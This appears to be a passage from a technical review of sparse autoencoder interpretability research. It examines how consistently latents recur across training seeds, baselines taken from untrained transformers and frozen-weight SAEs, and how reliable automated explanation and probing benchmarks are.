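Scores can also rise because of the training process, without reflecting learned structure. Liu tried resampling, a common technique that gives dead latents new directions during training. The MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the jump to the training process and calls it a phantom consistency. A plausible explanation is that resampling often points dead latents at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. If SAEs from two seeds reconstruct the same inputs badly, their dead latents receive nearly the same new directions, much as shared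 starting weights make dictionaries match. Correcting 0.888 for a random baseline of 0.30 still leaves 0.84, so this artefact is exposed by measuring again later in training, not by comparing with a random dictionary.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

A latent may fail to recur even when both SAEs represent the same part of activation space. If activations vary in every direction within a subspace, with no preferred axes, an SAE can cover that subspace with many different sets of directions, and each seed may produce a different set. Every direction would then look like an orphan, even though both dictionaries span the whole subspace.

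Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They took the decoder directions of one seed's unstable latents and found the r perpendicular axes that capture the most of their total squared length. The same axes captured about the same share of the squared length of the decoder directions of another seed's unstable latents.

This overlap should be compared with that of a random subspace, which is above zero. A random subspace of r dimensions captures a fraction r/768 of any direction on average. The unstable latents spread over some 450 to 500 effective dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of them. The activations are also generally concentrated in some directions, which would raise the figure further, so the overlap alone is fairly weak evidence of a subspace specific to unstable latents.

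In a second, more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell unstable latents from all others by their decoder directions, then applied it to latents from a different seed. It did about as well there as on the seed it was trained on, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of around 0.7. About a tenth of latents are unstable, so labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable latents therefore occupy a recognisable region that recurs across seeds.

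Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic example in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly in every seed, but the features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. The researchers took this as confirmation that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different axes within a shared plane.

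That explanation is incomplete because random directions in a plane often match by chance. Two of them have a cosine above 0.7 whenever they are within about 45 degrees of each other, which happens a quarter of the time. If the second SAE had 20 latents spread around the plane, at least one would almost certainly be that close to any given latent from the first, and recurrence would be near 100%. The learned directions must therefore extend well outside the plane, or each SAE must use very few latents for it. The explanation works better in higher dimensions. A thousand random directions within a shared 100-dimensional subspace have an average best-match cosine of only about 0.32, so almost none would count as recurring.

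Unstable latents also matter less to the model. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to offset the fact that unstable latents activate less often and more weakly. Explanations of unstable latents tend to be about spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the explanations of stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

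In *PhysSAE*, an extreme case, decoder directions match across seeds barely better than chance, but latent activations correlate strongly. The paper's explanation is that when activations have so few effective dimensions, many sets of directions can produce the same latent activations. It therefore interprets latents by where they are active.

But that correlation needs its own baseline. One network failed almost completely to solve its equation, with a relative error of 0.98, yet its latents still matched across SAE seeds at 0.84. A network that solved its equation well scored 0.81. High agreement between activations doesn't require the network to have learned anything useful. When *PhysSAE* compared only the latents that best tracked a physical quantity, the failed network's score dropped to 0.48, while the network for the heat equation scored 0.81.

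### Matching directions with different effects

Decoder matching can also be too generous. Two latents may add the same direction but activate on different inputs, so that removing one has a different effect from removing the other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each pair of matched latents, the study removed one latent's contribution from a layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change δ in the output. It then did the same with the other latent, giving δ′, and computed

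error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. The study calls a match strong if the encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent.

| Setting | Strong matches, of 2,560 pairs | Pairs that pass | Share of strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 59% |
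| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 2,016 | 1,790 | 89% |

No weak match passed in any of these settings. Strong matches often failed too, including 208 of the 512 in the first setting. Counting shared latents would therefore overstate how many of them a researcher could swap between SAEs.

A short calculation explains why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. Consider the layer where the removal takes place. A latent with activation z and unit direction a contributes za, and its match contributes z′a′. The squared difference is z² + z′² − 2zz′c, where c is the cosine between the two directions. Summing over all positions in the images and dividing by the sum of z² gives

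layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where r is the ratio of the two latents' overall activation sizes and ρ is the cosine between their activations. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², which occurs at r = cρ. To get this down to 0.25, cρ has to be at least 0.87. So even if two latents activate on exactly the same inputs, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of at least 0.51. This layer error predicted whether a pair would pass the output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so the same limit roughly applies at the output.

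The calculation also shows that one of the study's controls was almost certain to produce no passing pairs. In that control, the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Random directions in 768 dimensions rarely match at much more than 0.13, which makes the layer error at least about 0.98. A more informative control used SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. These SAEs can learn the general shape of the activations but nothing else about them. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed, which is good evidence that the matches reflect more than the layer's favoured directions.

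Duplicate latents can also produce a high decoder score. Choi and colleagues developed a method that replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. An early version, trained on the image model CLIP with 12,288 latents, had an average match across seeds of 0.84, but 9,270 of the latents were near-copies of others. The finished method, which penalises similar latents that are active together, had one duplicate and scored 0.78.

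One-to-one matching doesn't prevent duplicate latents from inflating the score. If both dictionaries contain a hundred copies of one direction, the algorithm pairs copy with copy and counts a hundred good matches. Correcting for the random-dictionary baseline hardly changes the comparison either, reducing the two scores to about 0.81 and 0.74. Merging near-identical latents before matching removes the advantage from duplicates. When Choi and colleagues did this, the score of a version with thousands of duplicates fell, while the finished method's score stayed high.

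## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

A latent that recurs in every seed may still reveal nothing about what the model learned. Text has regularities of its own, and an SAE could find them in the activations of any network that passes them along. The way to check is to randomise the transformer's weights, train a new SAE on its activations, and evaluate that SAE exactly like the original. (This differs from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which keeps the trained model and randomises parts of the SAE.)

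*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this control to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs are TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as residual stream dimensions. Each was trained on 100 million tokens.

### Five versions of one model

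Heap and colleagues trained separate SAEs on five versions of each transformer:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, same mean and variance as the learned ones | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, same mean and variance as the learned ones | Random, matched in the same way |
| Initial checkpoint | Pythia's actual starting weights | Pythia's actual starting embeddings |
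| Noise inputs | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

The initial checkpoint is the most literal untrained baseline, but its weights also differ in size from the trained model's, which affects how fast activations grow from layer to layer. The re-randomised versions remove that difference by keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Comparing the two re-randomised versions shows how much the learned embeddings contribute, since these already place related words near each other.

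The last version instead shows how low the scores go when there is nothing to explain. Its weights are fully trained, but a word such as "cat" enters the network as a different random vector each time it appears, so nothing in the activations can depend consistently on the text. It isn't an untrained baseline, and scoring above it only shows that the activations depend on the text in some consistent way.

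### Explanation scores

Explanation scores work much as in Paulo and Belrose's study. A language model judge predicts a latent's activity from a written explanation alone. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes two versions of this test. In detection, the judge is given a mix of passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge predicts whether those tokens activated the latent.

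Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE and summarised the judge's answers with the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

Their appendices list individual results for Pythia-6.9B, with two randomly sampled latents from every fourth layer, or 16 latents per version. Averaging the fuzzing scores over the earlier and later layers gives:

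| Version | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 | All 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Initial checkpoint | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Noise inputs | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

With guessing as the baseline, the trained model's corrected score is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which looks like good evidence that the SAE found meaningful features. With the untrained versions as the baseline, the score is between −0.11 and 0.09, depending on the version. Keeping the learned embeddings did not change the average.

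In the later layers, the trained model scores lower than the untrained ones. Averages of eight latents have standard errors of about 0.04, so the gap is only suggestive, but the examples show how it could arise. One latent from layer 28 of the trained model activates in passages about Procter & Gamble. It is described as a detector of "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and it scores 0.71. A latent from the same layer of the initial checkpoint activates on the token "old". It is explained as indicating age, although one of the examples is the surname Bartholdy. It scores 0.97, because the judge only has to find "old" in the text.

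An explanation can therefore score highly without correctly describing meaning. Another latent from an untrained transformer responds to the word "hand", mostly in the phrase "on the other hand". Its explanation mentions body parts and objects held in the hand, yet scores 0.92.

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the result, a commenter reported second-hand that several researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the results but attributed them partly to how the explanations were generated and scored. The examples above fit that view. A better explainer would probably have identified Procter & Gamble, which would raise the trained model's score, but it would have less effect on a latent that already scores 0.97.

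Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in a different model: SAEs trained on GPT-2 with random weights also have latents that can get high detection scores. They measured plain accuracy, however, which can be high even if the judge ignores the passages. They describe testing each latent on 14 passages: two with especially strong activations, ten from importance sampling, and two chosen at random. If importance sampling returns only passages that activate the latent, a judge that always answers yes is right at least 12 times out of 14, or 86% of the time, which is above the 82% average for a standard SAE on the trained GPT-2. The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem because a judge that gives every example the same answer scores 0.5.

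### Reconstruction

Explained variance and the cosine between original and reconstructed activations were also similar for trained and untrained Pythia models. The noise-input version was the hardest to reconstruct. Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size on Pythia-160M from 16 to 128 times the number of activation dimensions, and the number of active latents from 16 to 32, and the five versions kept the same order.

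One common measure of reconstruction has no useful value for an untrained model. Researchers often replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and record how much of the model's ability to predict text survives:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

Here L_original is the model's normal prediction error, L_SAE is the error with the reconstruction, and L_removed is the error with the activations deleted. An untrained model predicts text about as badly with its activations as without them, so the denominator is close to zero. The measure depends on what the model learned, but its untrained baseline is undefined rather than low.

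### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues did find one measure on which trained models differ. For each latent, they calculated how its activation is distributed over the vocabulary. If p_v is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and the value rises as its activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy increases with depth. In untrained models, it stays low. The same 16 example latents per version show the difference clearly:

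| Version | Entropy, layers 0 to 12 | Entropy, layers 16 to 28 | Fuzzing score, layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Initial checkpoint | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Noise inputs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

In the later layers, every latent from the trained model has an entropy above 0.41, while every latent from the three untrained versions is below 0.16. This separation is much stronger evidence than the differences in explanation score, even with so few latents.

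But entropy can't replace the explanation score, because the noise-input latents are meaningless and still have the same average entropy as the late trained ones, 0.52. A latent can activate on many different tokens because it represents something abstract, such as a phrase that warns the reader, or because it responds to nothing in particular. Only the trained model has late-layer latents that combine high entropy with an explanation score well above guessing. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a first attempt at measuring how abstract a latent is.

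Low entropy also doesn't prove that a latent was unlearned. In the first layers, the trained model's latents are nearly as tied to single tokens as the untrained model's. A trained network must represent the current word, so an SAE that finds this representation has found something real, even though it didn't require training.

### Why random layers look sparse

SAEs rely on the assumption that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This might hold in a trained network because training can favor representing many features in few dimensions. Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why it might also hold in a random network.

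The first is that the input already has this form and random layers preserve it. Suppose each input is

x = Dz + ε

where the columns of D are feature directions, z is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero, and ε is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The result has the same form, with new directions WD and noise covariance WΣWᵀ. The coefficients z haven't changed, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input. If W is wide and random, it also roughly preserves the angles between the directions, as with the image networks earlier. An SAE should therefore find the new directions about as easily as the original ones, even though W is untrained.

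Real networks also contain non-linear functions, which the algebra doesn't cover. The second suggestion is that random non-linear layers add apparent sparsity. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 feature directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. A standard SAE recovered these directions almost perfectly when its sparsity penalty was in the right range. The team then passed the data through a random network with one hidden ReLU layer and trained SAEs on the outputs. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian data that had the same mean and variance but no sparse features.

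At the same explained variance, the SAEs could represent the sparse input data with much sparser codes than the Gaussian input data. The difference was much smaller for the random network's outputs, which the SAEs could represent fairly sparsely for both datasets. The random network therefore made the Gaussian data look as if it had sparse features, although it had none.

Some of this apparent sparsity may simply come from a component that all the outputs share. By the kernel formula for random layers, one ReLU layer gives unrelated inputs an average similarity of 0.32, so roughly a third of each output's squared length lies along a shared direction. The SAEs in this test had no decoder bias, so they had to represent this constant component with latents, and a few latents could do so for every input. How much this improves explained variance depends on whether it is measured around the mean.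 Subtracting the average output before training the SAE would show how much of the sparsity comes from the shared component.

The test on real word vectors supports the same conclusion. GloVe vectors, which are based on how often words occur together, were only slightly easier to represent sparsely than matching Gaussian data, and both became easier after passing through a random network. This supports the first suggestion less strongly than one might expect from the algebra, because GloVe vectors don't look much sparser than noise to begin with.

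Apparent sparsity alone also can't account for the explanation scores. A latent can be active on a few inputs that share nothing a judge could recognise, and the noise-input version scores no better than guessing. A high score requires the same token to produce similar activations each time, which a fixed random network guarantees. Single-token latents then arise almost automatically, and the judge can easily recognise what their inputs have in common.

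### Studies in which the baseline separated

Other researchers have found clear differences between trained and untrained models. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights, they could interpret only its single-token latents. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does, and automated explanation scores supported the distinction.

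*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen et al., 2024) used transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The board position is known after every move, so the study could check whether latents correspond to facts such as a knight standing on a particular square. SAEs on the trained models did far better than SAEs on random ones. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), which studies a protein language model, also found a clear separation between trained and random models when it compared latents with known biological annotations.

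The choice of metric probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Whether a knight is on a certain square usually depends on the whole game so far, so a latent that responds only to the current token can't track it. Biological annotations such as binding sites similarly depend on more than one amino acid. But a latent that responds to a single token can still get a high explanation score, because an explanation like "activates on the word vegetables" describes it completely and accurately. An untrained Pythia latent with nearly that explanation scored 0.96.

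The type of data matters too, and these studies changed it along with the evaluation method. An English token is often a meaningful word, so a latent for one token already looks like a concept, whereas a single chess move or amino acid carries much less meaning on its own. Heap and colleagues likewise suggest that sparse structure may match human concepts in language but not in chess. To separate the two factors, one could run explanation scoring on the chess models, or test text SAEs against context-dependent facts, such as whether a word is inside a quotation.

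Model size is a less convincing explanation. Bricken and colleagues used a very small transformer, and the gap between trained and untrained models might close as models grow, but Heap and colleagues describe the trained and untrained curves in their appendix as similar even for the 70M Pythia model. Larger Pythia models also had larger dictionaries, from about 33,000 latents at 70M parameters to 262,000 at 6.9B. A dictionary larger than the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens has room for a latent for every token, which would raise untrained scores. But results on Pythia-160M changed little as the dictionary grew from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents.

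The SAEs were also trained on activations from different parts of the network. Bricken and colleagues used the activations of a feedforward layer, while the Pythia SAEs were trained on the residual stream, which starts with the token's own embedding. Single-token latents might be easier to find in the residual stream, though nobody has compared the two locations directly in untrained models.

### A narrower title

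The Pythia study first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised version, published at ICLR 2026, is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title is better because it is about metrics. The old one could be read to mean that SAEs find nothing in trained models that they wouldn't find in random ones, which the entropy results contradict.

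Heap and colleagues likewise claim only that high average scores don't by themselves guarantee that an SAE has recovered learned features the model uses in its computations, not that it has failed to. They regard the usual metrics as useful, but recommend adding untrained baselines and measures of how abstract the latents are. The added compute is manageable for small models. On one A100 GPU, each version took about an hour for Pythia-160M and 70 hours for Pythia-6.9B.

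### Do seeds agree on an untrained transformer?

These scores don't measure whether two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same untrained transformer would find the same latents. If the latents did match, the agreement between seeds on trained models would come largely from the text and architecture. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. They call the experiment a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain scan in which a dead salmon appeared to have brain activity because the analysis hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

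One experiment kept the architecture and SAE settings the same, replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, and counted how many latents recurred across seeds. On the trained model, a large share of latents were stable over a wide range of cosine similarity thresholds. On the random model, that share fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, although explanation scores did not.

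Usama and Chang found the opposite for whole layers, where untrained language models were more alike than trained ones. The results are compatible because CKA and mKNN compare how the inputs are arranged, while a dictionary match requires both SAEs to learn the same individual directions. Here, both SAEs were trained on the same network, so the inputs were arranged identically, but the SAEs still learned different directions.

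It's less obvious why they did. If most untrained latents stand for single tokens, as in Pythia, we would expect every seed to find the same tokens. One possible reason is that these SAEs had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so they could not give every token its own. They would have to represent many tokens as combinations of latents. With 64 latents active at once, a great many combinations would work about equally well, so each seed could settle on a different set.

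The Pythia examples contain some signs of this. One latent from an untrained model responds to "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", and another to "audio" and "laid". No property connects the words in each group, so there's little reason for a second SAE to group them in the same way. However, these SAEs have five times as many latents as the vocabulary has tokens, so a shortage of latents can't be the only cause. Perhaps 100 million tokens of training weren't enough for the SAEs to separate the words.

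The GPT-2 result is good evidence that the stability of TopK SAEs on the trained model doesn't come from the text alone. Its main limitation is that it covers only one SAE architecture, with settings chosen for a trained model. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs on trained GPT-2, and they may also be more stable on a random one. If so, training would account for less of their stability than it appears to.

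A fuller experiment would go roughly as follows:

1. Take a small model such as Pythia-160M in its trained, re-randomised and initial versions, with several random draws of the weights.
2. Train at least ten SAEs on each, differing only in their seeds, for both TopK and L1 types.
3. Vary the dictionary from well below to well above the vocabulary size, and the number of active latents from a few to 64.
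4. Compare trained and untrained models at equal explained variance, leaving out dead latents.
5. Report PW-MCC and the shared fraction, each with its random-dictionary baseline, along with the correlation between matched latents' activations.

The SAEs would also need to be trained for long enough, with measurements along the way, because Liu found that agreement between seeds can lag far behind reconstruction. SAEs on an untrained model might take longer to agree, and a single early measurement would make this slow convergence look like instability.

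If the lack-of-room explanation is right, agreement on the untrained model in this experiment should rise sharply once the dictionary is larger than the vocabulary and only a few latents are active per token. If agreement stays near the random-dictionary baseline, untrained activations probably have no preferred directions for an SAE to find. If it rises to the trained model's level, stability has the same weakness as the explanation scores, at least for large dictionaries, and researchers would need to correct it with an untrained-model baseline too.

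## Sparse autoencoders that stay close to their random starting weights

Randomising a transformer's weights shows whether an SAE's scores depend on what the transformer learned. To test whether they depend on what the SAE learned, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained transformer in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and held some of the SAE's weights at or near their random starting values. Some of these restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard benchmarks. If ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting weights, two that start from the same weights will match each other regardless of what they learned.

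### Three restricted SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues restricted SAEs in three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value while the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps the encoder weights random, so chance largely decides which inputs each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its start. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has gone further.

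They trained these SAEs and unrestricted ones on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. Besides reconstruction and explanation scores, they used two benchmarks. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession, from other texts, and measures how accurately that latent predicts the concept, with guessing scoring 0.5. The other benchmark, RAVEL, tests causal editing. An edit might copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

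These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
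| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

In the paper's main comparisons, restricted SAEs scored 0.79 against 0.85 for fully trained SAEs on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Each comparison uses the restricted SAE that did best on that measure, and no single one achieved all four scores. For example, the frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing.

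The corrected probing score depends heavily on the baseline. The fully trained SAE scores (0.72 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.44 with guessing as the baseline, but only (0.72 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69) = 0.10 with the frozen decoder as the baseline. The accuracy gap between full training and the frozen decoder grows when the probe can use five latents instead of one. On Gemma, accuracy is then 0.85 for full training and 0.80 for the best frozen decoder, which makes about a third more mistakes.

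### Where full training still wins

Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests per measure, comparing full training with five restricted versions for two SAE designs and three layers across the two models. There were five versions because they tried two kinds of random start for the frozen encoder and decoder. Full training was significantly better in all 30 tests on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. The gap was therefore not significant in 19 of the 60 probing and editing tests, which is about a third, though they describe it as roughly a quarter.

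Sorting these tests by the type of restriction gives a clearer result:

| Restricted version | Full training significantly better on probing | Full training significantly better on editing |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Frozen decoder or encoder | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

Fully trained SAEs usually outperform SAEs with a fully frozen part, so the claim that restricted SAEs match trained ones rests mainly on results from the soft-frozen decoder. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two versions perform equally well. For example, probing scores of 0.81 and 0.76 on a later Gemma layer did not differ significantly.

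The editing scores on Llama are weak evidence about either version. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. With the failed SAE as the baseline, the corrected score is (0.527 − 0.485)/(1 − 0.485) = 0.08, so a restricted SAE that comes close to the fully trained one has matched only a small improvement over the baseline.

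A soft-frozen decoder can also learn directions that partially represent features. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along any perpendicular line. In a dictionary of this size, the starting direction nearest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Training can raise that cosine to about 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.67, and the encoder is free to respond to exactly the right inputs. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and they conclude that an SAE can do well on standard metrics without learning meaningful directions. Their calculation does not account for partial matches. The soft-frozen decoder therefore tests whether a benchmark requires accurate directions, rather than whether it requires learning.

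### Benchmarks that don't depend on the decoder

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark suite that supplied the probing and editing tests. As part of the audit, Chanin made two damaged copies of a public SAE for the same Gemma layer. One copy had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents about the same.

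| Version | Probing, five latents | Interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random throughout | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or interpretability, because both depend only on when latents activate. Freezing the decoder therefore doesn't randomise what these two benchmarks measure, since the encoder still learns from real activations even with random decoder directions. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for interpretability, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

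The fully random SAE scored lower than the original on every benchmark in the audit, so these benchmarks can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. But Chanin warns that its scores are high enough that someone could mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one. With the fully random SAE as the baseline, the original's corrected scores are 0.45 for probing and 0.31 for interpretability.

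Chanin also ran each benchmark five times on one SAE, varying only the benchmark's own randomness, to find the smallest difference reliably detectable between two single runs. For probing with one latent, that difference is 0.035. The headline probing gap of 0.03 is smaller, and it was not significant over three seeds. The interpretability gap, also 0.03, comes from a single run on 200 latents. At that sample size, repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.010, which puts the smallest detectable difference at about 0.04 or more. So neither gap is good evidence on whether full training helps.

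Probing scores also saturate, so two SAEs can have the same score even when their dictionaries differ quite a bit in quality. On synthetic data with known features, Chanin found that probes allowed to use 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE. The average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Learned features clearly improve results on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match corresponding items, including statements in formal mathematics and terms in different languages. Replacing the encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity made the results significantly worse in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random encoder also did worse than the model's raw activations on every task.

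An early abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version concludes only that current metrics cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, a claim the evidence supports much better. It recommends training all three restricted versions alongside any new type of SAE and judging the gap between the new SAE and the restricted versions separately for each metric.

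### Good reconstruction without the true features

In the paper's synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues checked whether fully trained SAEs, rather than restricted ones, find features that are known to exist. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations with about 20 of them active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a match above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. Random directions of this size have an average best match of about 0.35 and practically never reach 0.8, so TopK's result can't be due to chance.

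In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

These percentages weight rare and common features equally, which makes the failure look more complete than it is. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. Given the frequencies in the test, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Still, three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the features while explaining most of the variance, so reconstruction is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found.

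TopK performed best here, unlike in Choi and colleagues' largest synthetic test. Its advantage also didn't extend to Gemma, where restricted TopK SAEs again scored close to the fully trained one.

### What shared starting weights do to a similarity score

On Gemma, two SAEs with frozen decoders and independent random starting weights have a match score of about 0.09, the chance level for dictionaries of this size. If they start from the same weights, the score is exactly 1 because the decoder directions never move. When the directions can move a little, sharing starting weights has a weaker but still large effect on the score.

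Suppose two SAEs share a starting direction u, and training moves each to a cosine of 0.8 with it:

a = 0.8u + 0.6v
b = 0.8u + 0.6w

Here v and w are the directions in which the SAEs moved, both perpendicular to u. The cosine between a and b is 0.64 + 0.36(v·w). If the two SAEs learned nothing in common, v and w are independent, and in 2,304 dimensions their dot product is within a few hundredths of zero, so the cosine between a and b is about 0.64. If the SAEs moved in exactly opposite directions, the cosine would still be 0.28, three times the chance level.

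Correcting 0.64 for the random-dictionary baseline, which assumes independent starts, barely helps: (0.64 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09) = 0.60.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on Gemma. The last two columns below are calculated as if every direction moved as far as its limit allows.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Explained variance | Editing | Closest possible approach to an arbitrary feature | Match between two SAEs with a shared start |
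|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Tightening the limit makes the SAE worse while making it look more stable. The shared fraction is even more misleading. At a limit of 0.80, almost no pairs would pass the usual threshold of 0.7, but at 0.90 almost all would. The switch happens at a cosine of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with the start. Requiring the encoder to match too doesn't help if the encoder also stays close to a shared start.

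By contrast, if two soft-frozen SAEs had independent starting weights and each moved as close as it could to the same real feature, they would match at only about 0.67² = 0.45. Two SAEs that learned the same feature would thus score lower than two that shared only their starting weights.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs undergo "lazy training", in which small adjustments to random weights account for most of the improvement. In one JumpReLU SAE, most directions were still close to their starting values after 5% of training, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. After 10% of training, the directions' cosine similarities with their starting values were concentrated near 0.8. This fits Liu's finding that reconstruction settles long before dictionaries from different seeds start to match.

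But the first tenth of training is weak evidence of where directions end up. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B matched across seeds with a cosine of 0.79. If two independent directions match that closely because both approach the same feature, each must have a cosine of about 0.89 with it. A direction that started with a cosine of 0.09 to the feature would then have a cosine of at most about 0.54 with its start. So SAEs can move well beyond the soft-frozen limit, at least with that design and training.

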